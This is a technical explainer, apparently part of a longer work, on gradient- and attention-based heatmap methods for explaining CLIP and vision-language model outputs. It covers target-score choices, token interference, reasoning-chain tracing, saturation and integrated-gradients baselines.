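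o = Σᵢ softmax(q · kᵢ / √C) vᵢ

The vector q comes from the class token, kᵢ and vᵢ come from patch i, and C is their length. Grad-ECLIP uses the vectors vᵢ as the feature map. The weight of channel c is the gradient w_c = ∂S/∂o_c, and the score of patch i is

Hᵢ = ReLU( λᵢ Σ_c w_c vᵢ_c )

Zhao and colleagues set λᵢ by rescaling the products q · kᵢ to run from 0 to 1, instead of using the model's softmax attention weights. They found that softmax puts nearly all the weight on a few patches, which makes the heatmap look much like raw attention. For three patches with scaled products of 10, 8 and 2, softmax gives weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003, while rescaling to the 0-to-1 range gives 1, 0.75 and 0. With the softmax weights, Hᵢ would be the same attention-times-gradient product that T-MM computes for a layer with one head.

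Grad-ECLIP also runs CLIP's attention with a single head instead of the usual 12. With all 12, the heatmaps highlighted some of the surroundings as well as the object. The heatmaps are therefore clean partly because the computation was changed, and CLIP itself may use some of the surroundings they leave out. Still, Grad-ECLIP beat both Grad-CAM and T-MM in removal tests on ImageNet, which suggests that the changes help more than they hurt, at least for short class names.

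The same procedure can score the words of the text by starting from the end-of-sentence token. It can't be applied directly to models such as ALBEF, which add cross-attention after the encoders, because it assumes that the last attention output has a roughly linear relation to the final image vector.

### Adjectives, nouns and neighbouring concepts

A heatmap for "red bus" may highlight the red bus, but it doesn't show which part of the highlight belongs to "red" and which to "bus", because CLIP compresses the whole phrase into one vector before comparing it with the image. Zhao and colleagues used 60 photos to test how the words combine, comparing the heatmap for each phrase with the sum of the heatmaps for its words. The cosine similarity was 0.975 for adjectives and nouns that fitted the photo, against 0.787 when they multiplied the word heatmaps instead.

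Adding the two words' scores keeps regions that match either word, whereas multiplying them would have kept only regions that match both. For "young horse", the older horses therefore stayed highlighted and the young one only became brighter. For "white horse", the heatmap highlighted the horses even though none in the photo was white. Taking the larger of the two word scores at each position did nearly as well as adding them, with a similarity of 0.962, so the experiment is stronger evidence against multiplication than for addition.

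Some words hardly affected the heatmap. On 50 computer-generated scenes of simple objects, Zhao and colleagues compared heatmaps with the outlines of the objects that a word described. The mean cosine similarity was 0.67 for colours, 0.60 for shapes, 0.58 for materials, 0.46 for sizes and 0.28 for locations. The heatmap for "left sphere" matched the outline no better than the heatmap for "sphere". This could be a weakness of the heatmaps, but other researchers have also found that CLIP handles spatial relations poorly.

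In *What does CLIP see per token?*, Khan and Lee (2026) make a heatmap for each word without using gradients. They project the final vectors of all text tokens and image patches into the space where CLIP compares images with texts, then compute the cosine similarity between each token and each patch. To get finer detail, they average the results over 25 shifted copies of the image. In their examples, "left" and "right" get clearly different heatmaps. But CLIP's match score doesn't use the final patch vectors, as the blank gradient at the last layer shows. A patch can resemble the word "left" without having affected the score, so these heatmaps are better evidence of what CLIP's vectors contain than of what its answer depended on.

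Related concepts cause a different problem. If the photo shows a horse and a dog, the heatmap for "sheep" often highlights them. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, trace this to the angles between text vectors. Let a_A be the vector for something in the photo, such as "dog", and a_B the vector for something absent, such as "sheep", both of length 1. Then

a_B = cos θ · a_A + r

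where θ is the angle between them and r is the part of "sheep" that has nothing in common with "dog". If the heatmap V depends linearly on the text vector, it splits in the same way:

V_B = cos θ · V_A + V_r

The first term is a fainter copy of the dog's heatmap, but after the usual rescaling it may look just as strong as the original. Text vectors usually overlap. Among all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names, the mean cosine was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.097.

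The formula is only approximate for T-MM, which drops negative values and multiplies layers together. Even for methods closer to linear, similarity between the text vectors explains only a small part of the false highlighting. Its correlation with the amount of false highlighting ranged from 0.18 for T-MM to 0.35 for Grad-CAM, or about 3% to 12% of the variation.

To reduce the leakage, Bilgiç and colleagues remove whatever the text vector shares with a list of related concepts, then compute the heatmap from the rest of the vector. In their main version, a language model wrote the list: 15 things that look similar, 15 that often appear in the same scenes and 10 broader or narrower terms. They measured how well heatmap values separated the pixels of an object in the photo from the background and from heatmaps for absent objects, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For T-MM, the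 score rose from 77.6 to 80.1 on CLIP and from 55.5 to 62.6 on SigLIP, a similar model. The false highlights remained, however. Averaged over all the methods and models, the overlap score stayed at about 40 for absent objects and rose from 48.2 to 51.6 for objects in the photo.

It is debatable whether the original heatmaps were wrong. Suppose cos θ is 0.6, and the photo's vector has a component of 0.5 in the direction of "dog" and none along r. CLIP's score for "sheep" is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and all of it comes from the dog, so a heatmap that highlights the dog faithfully explains that score. After the correction, the score is 0 and the heatmap is blank, as a person would expect when there is no sheep. The corrected heatmap is useful for finding objects, but someone who wants to know why CLIP gave "sheep" a fairly high score needs the original.

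### Models that write their answers

A VLM that generates text usually handles image and text tokens in one sequence, so T-MM needs only its self-attention rule. But these models have many more layers than the ones T-MM was designed for, and their answers may be several sentences long. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) addresses both difficulties by adding weights to T-MM at three levels.

The first set of weights is for heads. GLIMPSE computes the positive part of attention times gradient, as T-MM does, but replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A head gets more weight if its attention falls on connections with large positive gradients. The weight depends on the ratio

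Σ (A ⊙ g)⁺ / Σ g⁺

where g is the gradient for that head. This is the head's average attention, counting each connection in proportion to its positive gradient. A softmax over the heads turns these ratios into weights. GLIMPSE then rescales each row of the combined matrix to add up to 1.

The second set is for layers. The weight of layer ℓ is proportional to

g_ℓ · exp(0.2 ℓ)

where g_ℓ measures the total size of the layer's gradients. The second factor favours late layers, on the assumption that they hold more of the meaning. It makes each layer count 1.22 times as much as the one before, and about 55 times as much as the layer 20 places earlier, unless the gradients say otherwise.

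GLIMPSE runs this procedure once for each token of the answer, then combines the heatmaps using a third set of weights. An answer token counts for more if the model gave it a high probability and if it drew heavily on the question. If "14" has a probability of 0.6 and an average relevance to the question of 0.05, the product is 0.03. If an opening "The" has a probability of 0.95 and an average relevance of 0.01, the product is 0.0095. Rescaled to sum to 1, these products give "14" 76% of the weight in the combined heatmap and "The" 24%.

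Shen tested GLIMPSE on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, partly by comparing heatmaps with maps people made by sharpening blurred photos. T-MM over all layers had a rank correlation of −0.153 with these maps, worse than chance. Using only the last 12 layers raised this to 0.171, and GLIMPSE reached 0.250. GLIMPSE also did better in removal tests. But when Shen removed its preference for late layers, its correlation fell to −0.167, so nearly all of its advantage over plain T-MM depends on the assumption that late layers matter more. Shen also reports the settings that scored best, but a different model might need others.

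The token weights make the combined heatmap less useful for finding errors in an answer. In one of Shen's examples, the model listed noodles among the dishes on a table where there were none. The heatmap for "noodles" highlighted a region with nothing like noodles in it, but it contributed little to the combined heatmap because the model had given the word a low probability. A user may especially want an explanation of a low-probability word, and the word's own heatmap is more useful for that.

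GLIMPSE needs one backward pass per answer token, so a 40-token answer takes 40 passes. It also needs the full attention matrices, which for a 1,000-token sequence contain a million weights per head in each layer.

### From tokens back to pixels

All these methods produce one score per image token, and these scores must then be mapped back onto the image. For a single image with a fixed grid, this only requires reshaping the scores into the grid and enlarging it to the image's size. Current VLMs often process images in ways that make this mapping harder, and a mapping error can produce a convincing heatmap that highlights the wrong regions.

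Many models cut a large photo into tiles, encode each one separately, and add a small version of the whole photo for context. Suppose a model splits an 896 × 896 photo into four tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, adds a 448 × 448 overview, and turns each of the five images into 16 × 16 tokens, for a total of 1,280. The tokens cover the first tile from top to bottom before the second begins, so reshaping them all into one rectangle would scramble the photo. The software has to reshape each tile separately and put it back in its place. It also has to skip any special tokens that the model inserts between rows or tiles, and cut off any padding the model added to make the photo square.

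Every pixel now has two scores, one from a tile token that covers 28 × 28 pixels of the original photo and one from an overview token that covers 56 × 56, the area of four tile tokens. If the scores are shares of a total, the overview token's score should be divided among the four tile-sized squares it covers. With an overview score of 0.4 and a tile score of 0.1, a square gets 0.4/4 + 0.1 = 0.2. Copying the whole 0.4 onto each square would give 0.5 and count the same influence four times. Showing the two heatmaps side by side is often more informative than adding them, because readers can see whether the model relied on fine detail or on the overview.

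Some models with several image encoders put the encoders' tokens one after another in the sequence, so each encoder's tokens need their own grid. Others join the encoders' vectors at each position into one token. That token gets a combined score, and separating the encoders' contributions requires following the gradient further back into each encoder.

When a model merges tokens, the heatmap can't recover the lost detail. If the model averages a fixed square of neighbouring patches, the heatmap has larger cells. Other models merge patches that look alike, wherever they are in the image. One token might then represent sky at both edges of the photo, and its score applies to the whole group. The software needs a record of which patches went into each token to draw the heatmap. Models that discard tokens leave gaps in the heatmap, but the missing patches may still have influenced the answer,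 because other tokens may have used their information before the model discarded them.

In some connectors, a fixed number of learned vectors gather information from the whole image by cross-attention, and the language model receives only those vectors from the image. They have no position in the image, so a heatmap method has to trace back through the connector, for example with T-MM's cross-attention rule.

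Tracing relevance back through the vision encoder can also help when every token has a position in the image. GLIMPSE traces relevance through the language model and stops at the image tokens. If the vision encoder has already copied the bus number into the token for a patch of road, the heatmap will highlight the road because the language model used that token, even though the evidence came from the bus.

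## How is an answer of many words reduced to one number that can be explained?

Every heatmap explains a single number, but an answer such as "The yellow sign says 14." has a logit and a probability for each token, and a probability for the whole sentence. GLIMPSE computes a heatmap for every token and then combines the heatmaps. The alternative is to combine the token scores into one target score and compute a single heatmap from it. In both cases, the choice of score can change which regions the heatmap highlights.

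### Logit, log-probability or lead over a rival

Suppose first that the answer is the single token "14". The simplest target score is its logit z. Another is its log-probability, which also depends on every other logit:

log p(k) = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Its gradient is

∂ log p(k)/∂x = ∂zₖ/∂x − Σⱼ p(j) · ∂zⱼ/∂x

The gradient of the token's log-probability is the gradient of its own logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. A pixel that raises every logit equally therefore gets a score of zero. Another option is to subtract the logit of a chosen alternative token, such as the logit of "14" minus the logit of "41".

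An invented model that can only answer "14", "41" or "none" shows how much the choice matters:

| Region hidden | Logits of "14", "41" and "none" | Fall in logit of "14" | Fall in log-probability of "14" | Fall in lead over "41" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9, 7, 5 | | | |
| Body of the bus | 7, 5, 5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Left edge of the number | 8, 8, 5 | 1 | 0.57 | 2 |

In this example, the body of the bus makes any route number more likely, and the left edge of the number determines the order of the digits. A heatmap for the logit would show the body twice as bright as the edge. One for the log-probability would show the edge much brighter than the body, and one for the lead over "41" would leave the body blank.

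The lead over a rival is the best choice for explaining why the model answered "14" and not "41". But the heatmap then depends on the rival. With "none" as the rival, hiding the body lowers the lead by 2 and hiding the edge lowers it by 1. Some models write numbers one digit at a time, so the comparison has to start at the first digit, where "14" and "41" already differ, or use the log-probabilities of both whole numbers.

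### Adding the same amount to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a more basic problem with logits. Take any function g of the image and add its value to every logit:

z̃ₖ(x) = zₖ(x) + g(x)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged for every image, because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. But it changes the gradient of each logit by ∂g/∂x. If g is 100 times the brightness of a patch of sky, the logit heatmap will highlight the sky for every answer, although the sky has no more effect on the model's choice than before. The gradients of the log-probability and of the difference between two answers' logits stay the same, because g cancels in both.

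This proves that logit heatmaps can mislead, but not that those of ordinary trained models do. The gradients of such models are fairly orderly in practice, and Srinivas and Fleuret suggest a reason. A classifier's logit can also be read as an estimate of how typical the photo is of its class, and this estimate may roughly match real photos even though nobody trained the classifier for that. When they trained small-photo classifiers to improve this match, the gradients became more structured and more explanatory, and worsening it had the opposite effect. If they are right, a logit heatmap partly shows what makes a photo typical of its class, which may differ from what made the model prefer one answer to another. They recommend that removal tests measure the change in probability or accuracy instead of logits.

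Log-probabilities have drawbacks too. When the model is almost certain of "14", the average in the gradient formula is almost equal to the logit gradient of "14", so the two terms nearly cancel and the heatmap fades. Srinivas and Fleuret show that two models can have nearly the same log-probabilities but very different gradients. A region can also raise the log-probability of "14" by lowering the logits of other tokens, without raising the logit of "14", which misleads a reader who takes the heatmap to show evidence for "14" itself.

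Researchers still use both single-token scores and scores summed over several tokens. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) explains the logit of the next token the model predicts. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds up log-probabilities over the content tokens of the answer.

### Which words of a sentence count

The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens:

log p(answer) = Σₜ log p(aₜ | earlier tokens, image, question)

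To compute this sum for an altered image, the software feeds the original answer back into the model and reads off the probability of each token. This method, called teacher forcing, keeps the text fixed even if the model would have generated a different answer for the altered image. A plain gradient of the sum takes only one backward pass, however long the answer is.

But many tokens in a sentence depend little on the image. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5 who had painted a picture, and it named Leonardo da Vinci. When shown a fully blurred version, it named Vincent van Gogh. They then measured how probable the original answer was with the blurred image. Words such as "painting", "was" and "by" were about as probable as before, and so were the later pieces of Leonardo's name, which the model could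 complete from the first piece.

They therefore score each token by its log-likelihood ratio, which compares its probability with the real image I and with the blurred image Ĩ:

LLRₜ = log p(aₜ | earlier tokens, I, question) − log p(aₜ | earlier tokens, Ĩ, question)

The method keeps the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold and sums their log-probabilities given the image being tested to get the target score. It always leaves out the first token of the answer, whose probability often drops a lot because that token determines how the rest of the sentence will go.

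With invented probabilities for the answer about the bus, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Probability with photo | Probability with blur | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| yellow | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.79 |
| sign | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| says | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 3.56 |
| . | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1, the method keeps "yellow" and "14". The target score for the original photo is log 0.30 + log 0.70 = −1.56, compared with −3.04 for the whole sentence. The heatmap will partly explain "yellow", which doesn't answer the question, because the method selects any word that depends on the image. If the model had predicted "14" from the text alone, the ratio for "14" would be near zero and the method would drop the word the reader cares about.

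Xing and colleagues compared their selection on LLaVA-1.5 with the probability of the whole sentence and with keywords chosen by an existing tagging tool. They made the heatmaps by optimising a mask over the image. In each cell below, the first number is the deletion score, which is lower when the target score falls quickly as the heatmap's brightest pixels are removed. The second is the insertion score, which is higher when the target score recovers quickly as those pixels are restored.

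| Dataset | Selected tokens | Whole sentence | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.403 / 0.784 | 0.367 / 0.809 |
| MMStar | 0.292 / 0.953 | 0.286 / 0.906 | 0.302 / 0.931 |
| CV-Bench | 0.402 / 0.965 | 0.409 / 0.967 | 0.402 / 0.899 |

Selection is best or tied for best in four of the six comparisons, but most of the gains are small, and on MMVP it performs almost the same as keywords. Xing and colleagues removed questions that the models could answer much the same way without the image, leaving 34% to 47% of each dataset. The results therefore don't show how well selection works when the image matters little.

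A token's dependence on the image can also be measured using the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one the model wrote. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) compares these probabilities with and without the image. If the image changes the second most likely token from "41" to "74" but doesn't change the probability of "14", the token the model wrote, the log-likelihood ratio is zero but this measure is not. The method was designed to estimate a model's uncertainty, but its values could also serve as token weights for a heatmap.

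### When "fork" lights up the plate

A heatmap can also explain a single word of a long answer, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, found that heatmaps for different words often overlap. In one caption by Qwen2-VL-2B, the heatmap for "fork" also highlighted the plate, which the caption had mentioned earlier. The researchers call this interference from earlier words.

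One cause is easy to see in methods that trace influence back from the answer, such as T-MM. The model may write "fork" partly because it has just written "plate", and the trace then leads through that word to the plate in the photo. Li and colleagues use a simpler kind of heatmap, often called a logit lens. For image token i, with final vector fᵢ, the score for a word is

A(i) = ReLU( fᵢ · w )

where w holds the output weights that the model uses to compute the word's logit. A is roughly the logit the word would get if the model had to write its next word at that image token. In a left-to-right model that reads the image before the text, later words can't change fᵢ. Overlap in this kind of heatmap must therefore arise because the image vectors resemble both words, much as CLIP's heatmap for "sheep" highlights a dog.

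Token Activation Map (TAM) subtracts the overlap. It first averages the heatmaps of all earlier words, in both the prompt and the answer, giving more weight to words more closely related to the current one. Earlier copies of the same word get no weight, since subtracting them would erase the evidence for it. The method then finds the multiple s of this average map E that comes closest to the current heatmap A, and keeps what is left over:

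s = (A · E) / (E · E), refined map = ReLU(A − sE)

Suppose the heatmap for "fork" has a score of 4 on the fork and 3 on the plate, and the average map has 1 and 4. Then s = (4 × 1 + 3 × 4) / (1 + 16) = 0.94. The fork keeps a score of 4 − 0.94 = 3.06, while the plate's score falls to 3 − 3.76 = −0.76, which the ReLU sets to 0. Before the ReLU, TAM applies a filter that removes isolated bright dots by sorting the values in each 3 × 3 window and giving more weight to those near the median.

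On photo captions by Qwen2-VL-2B, TAM raised the overlap between the heatmaps for object words and the outlines of those objects from 21.2% to 27.4%. For function words such as "the", the share of the image left dark rose from 51.9% to 68.4%. The subtraction accounts for most of the second gain but little of the first. Both measures test plausibility, and a method can score well on the second by highlighting almost nothing, as raw attention does with 92.9%. Heatmaps for numbers were fainter than those for objects, a drawback when explaining an answer such as "14".

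Li and colleagues chose plausibility because, they argue, hiding parts of the image makes the model write different text, which leaves no fixed answer to test. Teacher forcing avoids this problem. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* to test TAM alongside their own method.

Their method makes two changes. The first, evidence recomposition, is meant to make the heatmap depend less on the grid of image tokens. An object that straddles several tokens can get a patchy heatmap, and a slightly different grid would give different patches. The method therefore computes the heatmap with the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size, maps the results back onto the original and averages them. The second change is to the weights used in the average map that is subtracted. TAM gives most weight to related words,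 but Liang and colleagues give most weight to earlier positions where the model's list of likely next tokens differs most from the list at the current position. They reason that the maps of unrelated words are less likely to contain evidence for the current word.

The new weighting raised the dark share for function words from 68.4% to 91.4%, but object overlap was slightly lower, at 27.1%. A plain average of the earlier maps gave 27.8%, so the weighting of earlier words hardly matters for objects. Averaging over image sizes matters more, bringing the overlap to 29.4%. The subtraction also removes much of the wanted signal. For object words, it removed 58% of the heatmap's total inside the object, along with 83% of the total outside it.

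The removal test gives better evidence that these corrections do more than make the heatmap look tidier. Liang and colleagues hid the 30% of the image that was brightest in each heatmap and kept the text fixed. On Qwen2-VL-2B, the log-probability of the object word fell by 1.96 with the plain heatmap, 2.18 with TAM and 2.40 with their method. On InternVL2.5-8B, the falls were 0.48, 2.02 and 2.27. The test is needed because nothing in the model uses the image tokens' final vectors, so a logit-lens heatmap has no direct link to the answer. The test covers only object words in captions. If the model wrote "fork" because it had already detected a plate, the plate influenced the answer, and subtracting it makes the heatmap tidier but less faithful.

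### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

Many VLMs now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose the model writes "The display on the front reads 14" and gives "14" as its answer several sentences later. By then it can copy the number from its own text. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that models writing long reasoning attend disproportionately to the reasoning tokens and neglect the image tokens. A heatmap for the final "14" may therefore be almost blank, even though the bus number in the image determined the answer.

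Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, trace influence through the reasoning. They start with each token's direct contribution to the answer's logit, the part that attention carries straight to the answer position. For token p this is

c(p) = Σ αₚ (vₚ · u)

where the sum runs over all layers and heads, αₚ is the attention on token p, vₚ is the vector the head takes from it, and u holds the output weights of the answer token. The model has already computed these quantities while writing, so no extra pass is needed.

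For influence through the reasoning, they replace αₚ with a product of two attention weights: the reasoning token's attention on the patch and the answer's attention on the reasoning token. Suppose the reasoning contains the tokens "14" and "so". "14" places 0.3 of its attention on the bus number and 0.1 on the road, and "so" places 0.02 on each. The answer places 0.6 on "14" and 0.1 on "so". The combined weights are

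number: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.182

road: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.062

These weights then go into the formula for c(p), and a ReLU sets negative totals to zero. For a longer answer, the method sums the heatmaps of the answer tokens without rescaling them, so a preposition that depends little on the reasoning adds little to the sum.

The product is a rough estimate because both weights come from the same head and layer, whereas what a reasoning token picks up in one layer can reach later tokens only in the next. Gong and colleagues needed a fast method because they use the heatmaps as a training reward, and they acknowledge that gradient or perturbation methods may be more faithful. In removal tests on captions, hiding the heatmap's brightest 5% of pixels lowered the normalised likelihood of the text to 71.0, compared with 76.4 for the next-best method. Results were mixed when pixels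 were restored instead, and TAM did clearly better at 15%. Since captions involve little reasoning, these tests mainly support the direct heatmap and provide little evidence for the tracing.

Gong and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that indirect contributions are minor. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which a police officer's cap in a photo supported the answer through reasoning words such as "wearing" and "badge". Of 176 image patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct contribution, 51st by its strongest single path and 2nd when all paths were added.

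Their method, VTRACE, puts the direct contribution of every token to every later token into a matrix W. Multiplying W by itself gives the two-step paths, multiplying again gives the three-step paths, and so on:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

The constant γ sets the weight of longer paths, and I is the identity matrix. The sum always ends because a token can influence only the tokens after it. On the MMStar questions, with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE had an insertion score of 0.600 and a deletion score of 0.352 for image tokens. The best earlier method, a version of relevance propagation, scored 0.563 and 0.384.

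Tracing through fixed text still misses how the image led the model to write "14" in its reasoning. Once "14" is in the text, hiding the bus number may hardly lower the probability of the final "14". One remedy is to include the reasoning in the target score, as Yuan and colleagues do in their main tests. Another is to explain each reasoning step separately. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a region's effect on a step as the total fall in the log-probabilities of the step's tokens when the model can't attend to that region. For the sentence "The display on the front reads 14", this would reveal the bus number's role.

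Explaining every step is slow. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, relevance propagation took 2.6 seconds per ten tokens, or almost nine minutes for 2,000 tokens even if the rate stays constant. The study that reported this timing also proposes a faster method, which learns to use the model's attention weights to predict the effect of hiding a region. This method takes 0.024 seconds per ten tokens and predicted the measured effects about as well as relevance propagation did (0.72 against 0.71), while a simple average of the attention weights scored 0.40.

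### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion VLMs start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, often several words at a time. A word may depend on words to its right, and its probability changes from step to step. The log-probability of the answer is therefore not a simple sum over next-token predictions, and there is no fixed set of earlier words whose heatmaps could be subtracted.

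*Diffusion-CAM* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) sums the final logits of selected answer tokens to get the target score, then applies Grad-CAM to the image tokens at an intermediate layer. This works only at a step where the model's sequence still contains all the image tokens. In LaViDa, the diffusion model the paper describes, that is only the first step. Because the target is a sum of logits, adding the same amount to every logit would change this heatmap too.

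Four clean-up stages follow. One subtracts the heatmaps of repeated words, on the assumption that these are usually function words such as "a". This would wrongly subtract the heatmap for "bus" if an answer mentioned it twice.

On photo captions, the finished heatmaps overlapped with the objects by 30.1%, compared with 20.0% for a method designed for left-to-right models. Without the clean-up, the overlap was only 20.1%, so the gain came from the clean-up rather than the new target score or the choice of step. The layer also mattered, since the heatmap was 2.58 times as bright on the object as elsewhere at layer 10 but only 1.03 times as bright at layer 29. Zuo and colleagues measured only how well the heatmaps match outlined objects, so it is still unknown whether hiding the highlighted regions would change what a diffusion model writes.

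## Why can a gradient miss a region that matters, and how far does the baseline decide the result?

Even a well-chosen target score gives a blank heatmap if it has stopped responding to the evidence behind it. This is saturation, the problem in the two-number bus example. A function of two inputs is enough to reproduce it:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

At (1, 1) the inputs add up to 2, so f is 1. Lowering either input slightly leaves f at 1, so both gradients are 0. But f would be 0 if both inputs were 0, so together they produced the whole score.

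Saturation can occur without redundant evidence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a one-input network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0. A bus number much more legible than the model needs could have the same effect.

When a model is almost certain of its answer, a heatmap for the probability fades, just as one for the log-probability does. If the only possible answers are "14" and "41", the gradient of the probability p of "14" is

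∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · ∂(z₁₄ − z₄₁)/∂x

The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 when the model is undecided to about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the gradient shrinks about 250-fold. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which uses token scores to steer the output of VLMs, gives this shrinkage as a reason to avoid plain gradients. But the factor is the same for every pixel, so confidence alone makes a heatmap fainter without changing its pattern, and rescaling the heatmap to its brightest point cancels the effect. The min function does more damage because it removes some regions and leaves others, such as the glare on the windscreen. The shrinkage does matter when someone adds or compares unscaled gradients across tokens or photos, because the most confident answers then count least.

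### Adding up gradients along a path

The gradient of f is zero at (1, 1), but f must have risen somewhere between (0, 0) and there. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects the gradients along the way. It starts from a baseline input x′, a reference image meant to carry no information, and moves to the photo x in a straight line:

x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1

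By the chain rule, the target score F changes along this line at the rate

dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Each term in the sum belongs to one pixel value. Integrating a term from 0 to 1 gives that pixel's score:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x(α))/∂xᵢ dα

Since the terms add up to the rate of change of F, the integrals add up to its total change:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness. For f with the baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (α, α). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each input gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the difference between f(1, 1) and f(0, 0). The bus formula works the same way. If the baseline has neither number and no glare, each number gets 5 and the glare, which was all the plain gradient highlighted, gets −0.5, for a total of 9.5.

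Software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x(k/m))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

With five steps, only two of the five points fall where f is still rising, so each input gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Each step needs its own backward pass. By completeness, the scores should sum to F(x) − F(x′), so a noticeable difference means that more steps are needed. A matching sum doesn't prove that every pixel's score is accurate, since errors can cancel.

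### Is this the right way to divide the score?

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted the available tests of heatmaps. If a score falls after someone removes pixels, the cause may be that the network has never seen such an odd image. They argued from axioms instead. Besides completeness, they asked that

- an input that the model ignores gets a score of zero;
- two networks that always give the same outputs get the same heatmap;
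- the heatmap for a weighted sum of two networks is the weighted sum of their heatmaps, a property called linearity.

Citing an earlier proof from economics about how to share a project's costs, they state that only path methods always satisfy all four. These methods add up gradients along a path from baseline to input, which need not be straight. They then prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. A path that restores x₁ completely before changing x₂ would give x₁ the whole score of 1 and x₂ nothing, even though swapping the two leaves f unchanged.

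The proofs are weaker support than they may seem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over several paths also satisfies the axioms, and this can give a different answer. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0), x₁ is always the smaller input along the straight line, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score. Averaging over the two orders of restoring the inputs gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either result "somewhat subjective".

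An equal split is at least sensible for the two bus numbers, which nearly always match. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when two inputs are collinear, meaning their values rise and fall together, ranking one above the other amounts to a coin flip. Neighbouring pixels are often close to collinear too, so small differences between their scores mean little.

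### What each baseline hides

If the baseline for f is instead (1, 0), the path changes only x₂ and f equals 1 the whole way, so both inputs get zero attribution. Completeness still holds, because f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 0. In the street photo, this baseline would be a copy with the side number erased and the front number still readable. The model answers "14" for both images, so a blank heatmap is correct. Integrated gradients explains the difference in output between an image and its baseline, so changing the baseline changes which difference the heatmap explains.

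The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ brings back the blind spot of gradient times input, except that the baseline now decides where it falls. Any pixel value that is the same in the photo and the baseline gets a score of zero. Suppose the bus shows black digits on a yellow display:

| Baseline | What it removes | What gets little or no score |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | All colour and shape | The black digits |
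| White image | All colour and shape | White parts of the bus |
| Average colour | Shape and contrast | Areas close to that colour |
| Blurred photo | Fine detail such as digits | Large areas of even colour |

With a black baseline, the yellow around the digits can receive all the attribution for "14". A blurred baseline works better for that question because the blur destroys the digits and leaves most of the rest of the photo intact. But it fails for "What colour is the bus?" because the blurred photo still shows a yellow bus in the same position. The model would answer "yellow" for both images, so the scores would add up to almost zero.

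Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, argue that each baseline encodes an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. A black baseline, for example, represents missing information only if black pixels carry no information themselves. They compared several baselines, including black, blurred and noisy images, and found none that was best overall.

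The choice of baseline also affects what a negative score means. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients with a black baseline to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photos of the retina. The edges of the lesions got positive scores and the insides got negative ones, which they took as a sign that the network focuses on the edges. Strictly, a negative score means that raising those pixels from black to their actual brightness lowered the network's score. An eye doctor would probably rather know how the lesion differs from healthy tissue, which requires a baseline showing a healthy retina.

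Their own advice was to use a baseline that scores near zero and also looks empty. They added the second condition to rule out adversarial images, which are altered imperceptibly to fool a network. Such an image can score zero for "elephant" and still be full of shapes and edges, which would leave traces in the heatmap.

Even a black image may not be neutral for a VLM, because it is good evidence for "yes" if the question is "Is it night?" and for "black" if the question asks about a colour. Code can also produce the wrong baseline by accident. An array of zeros represents a black image if it is inserted before the software subtracts the average colour, but an image of the average colour if it is inserted afterwards.

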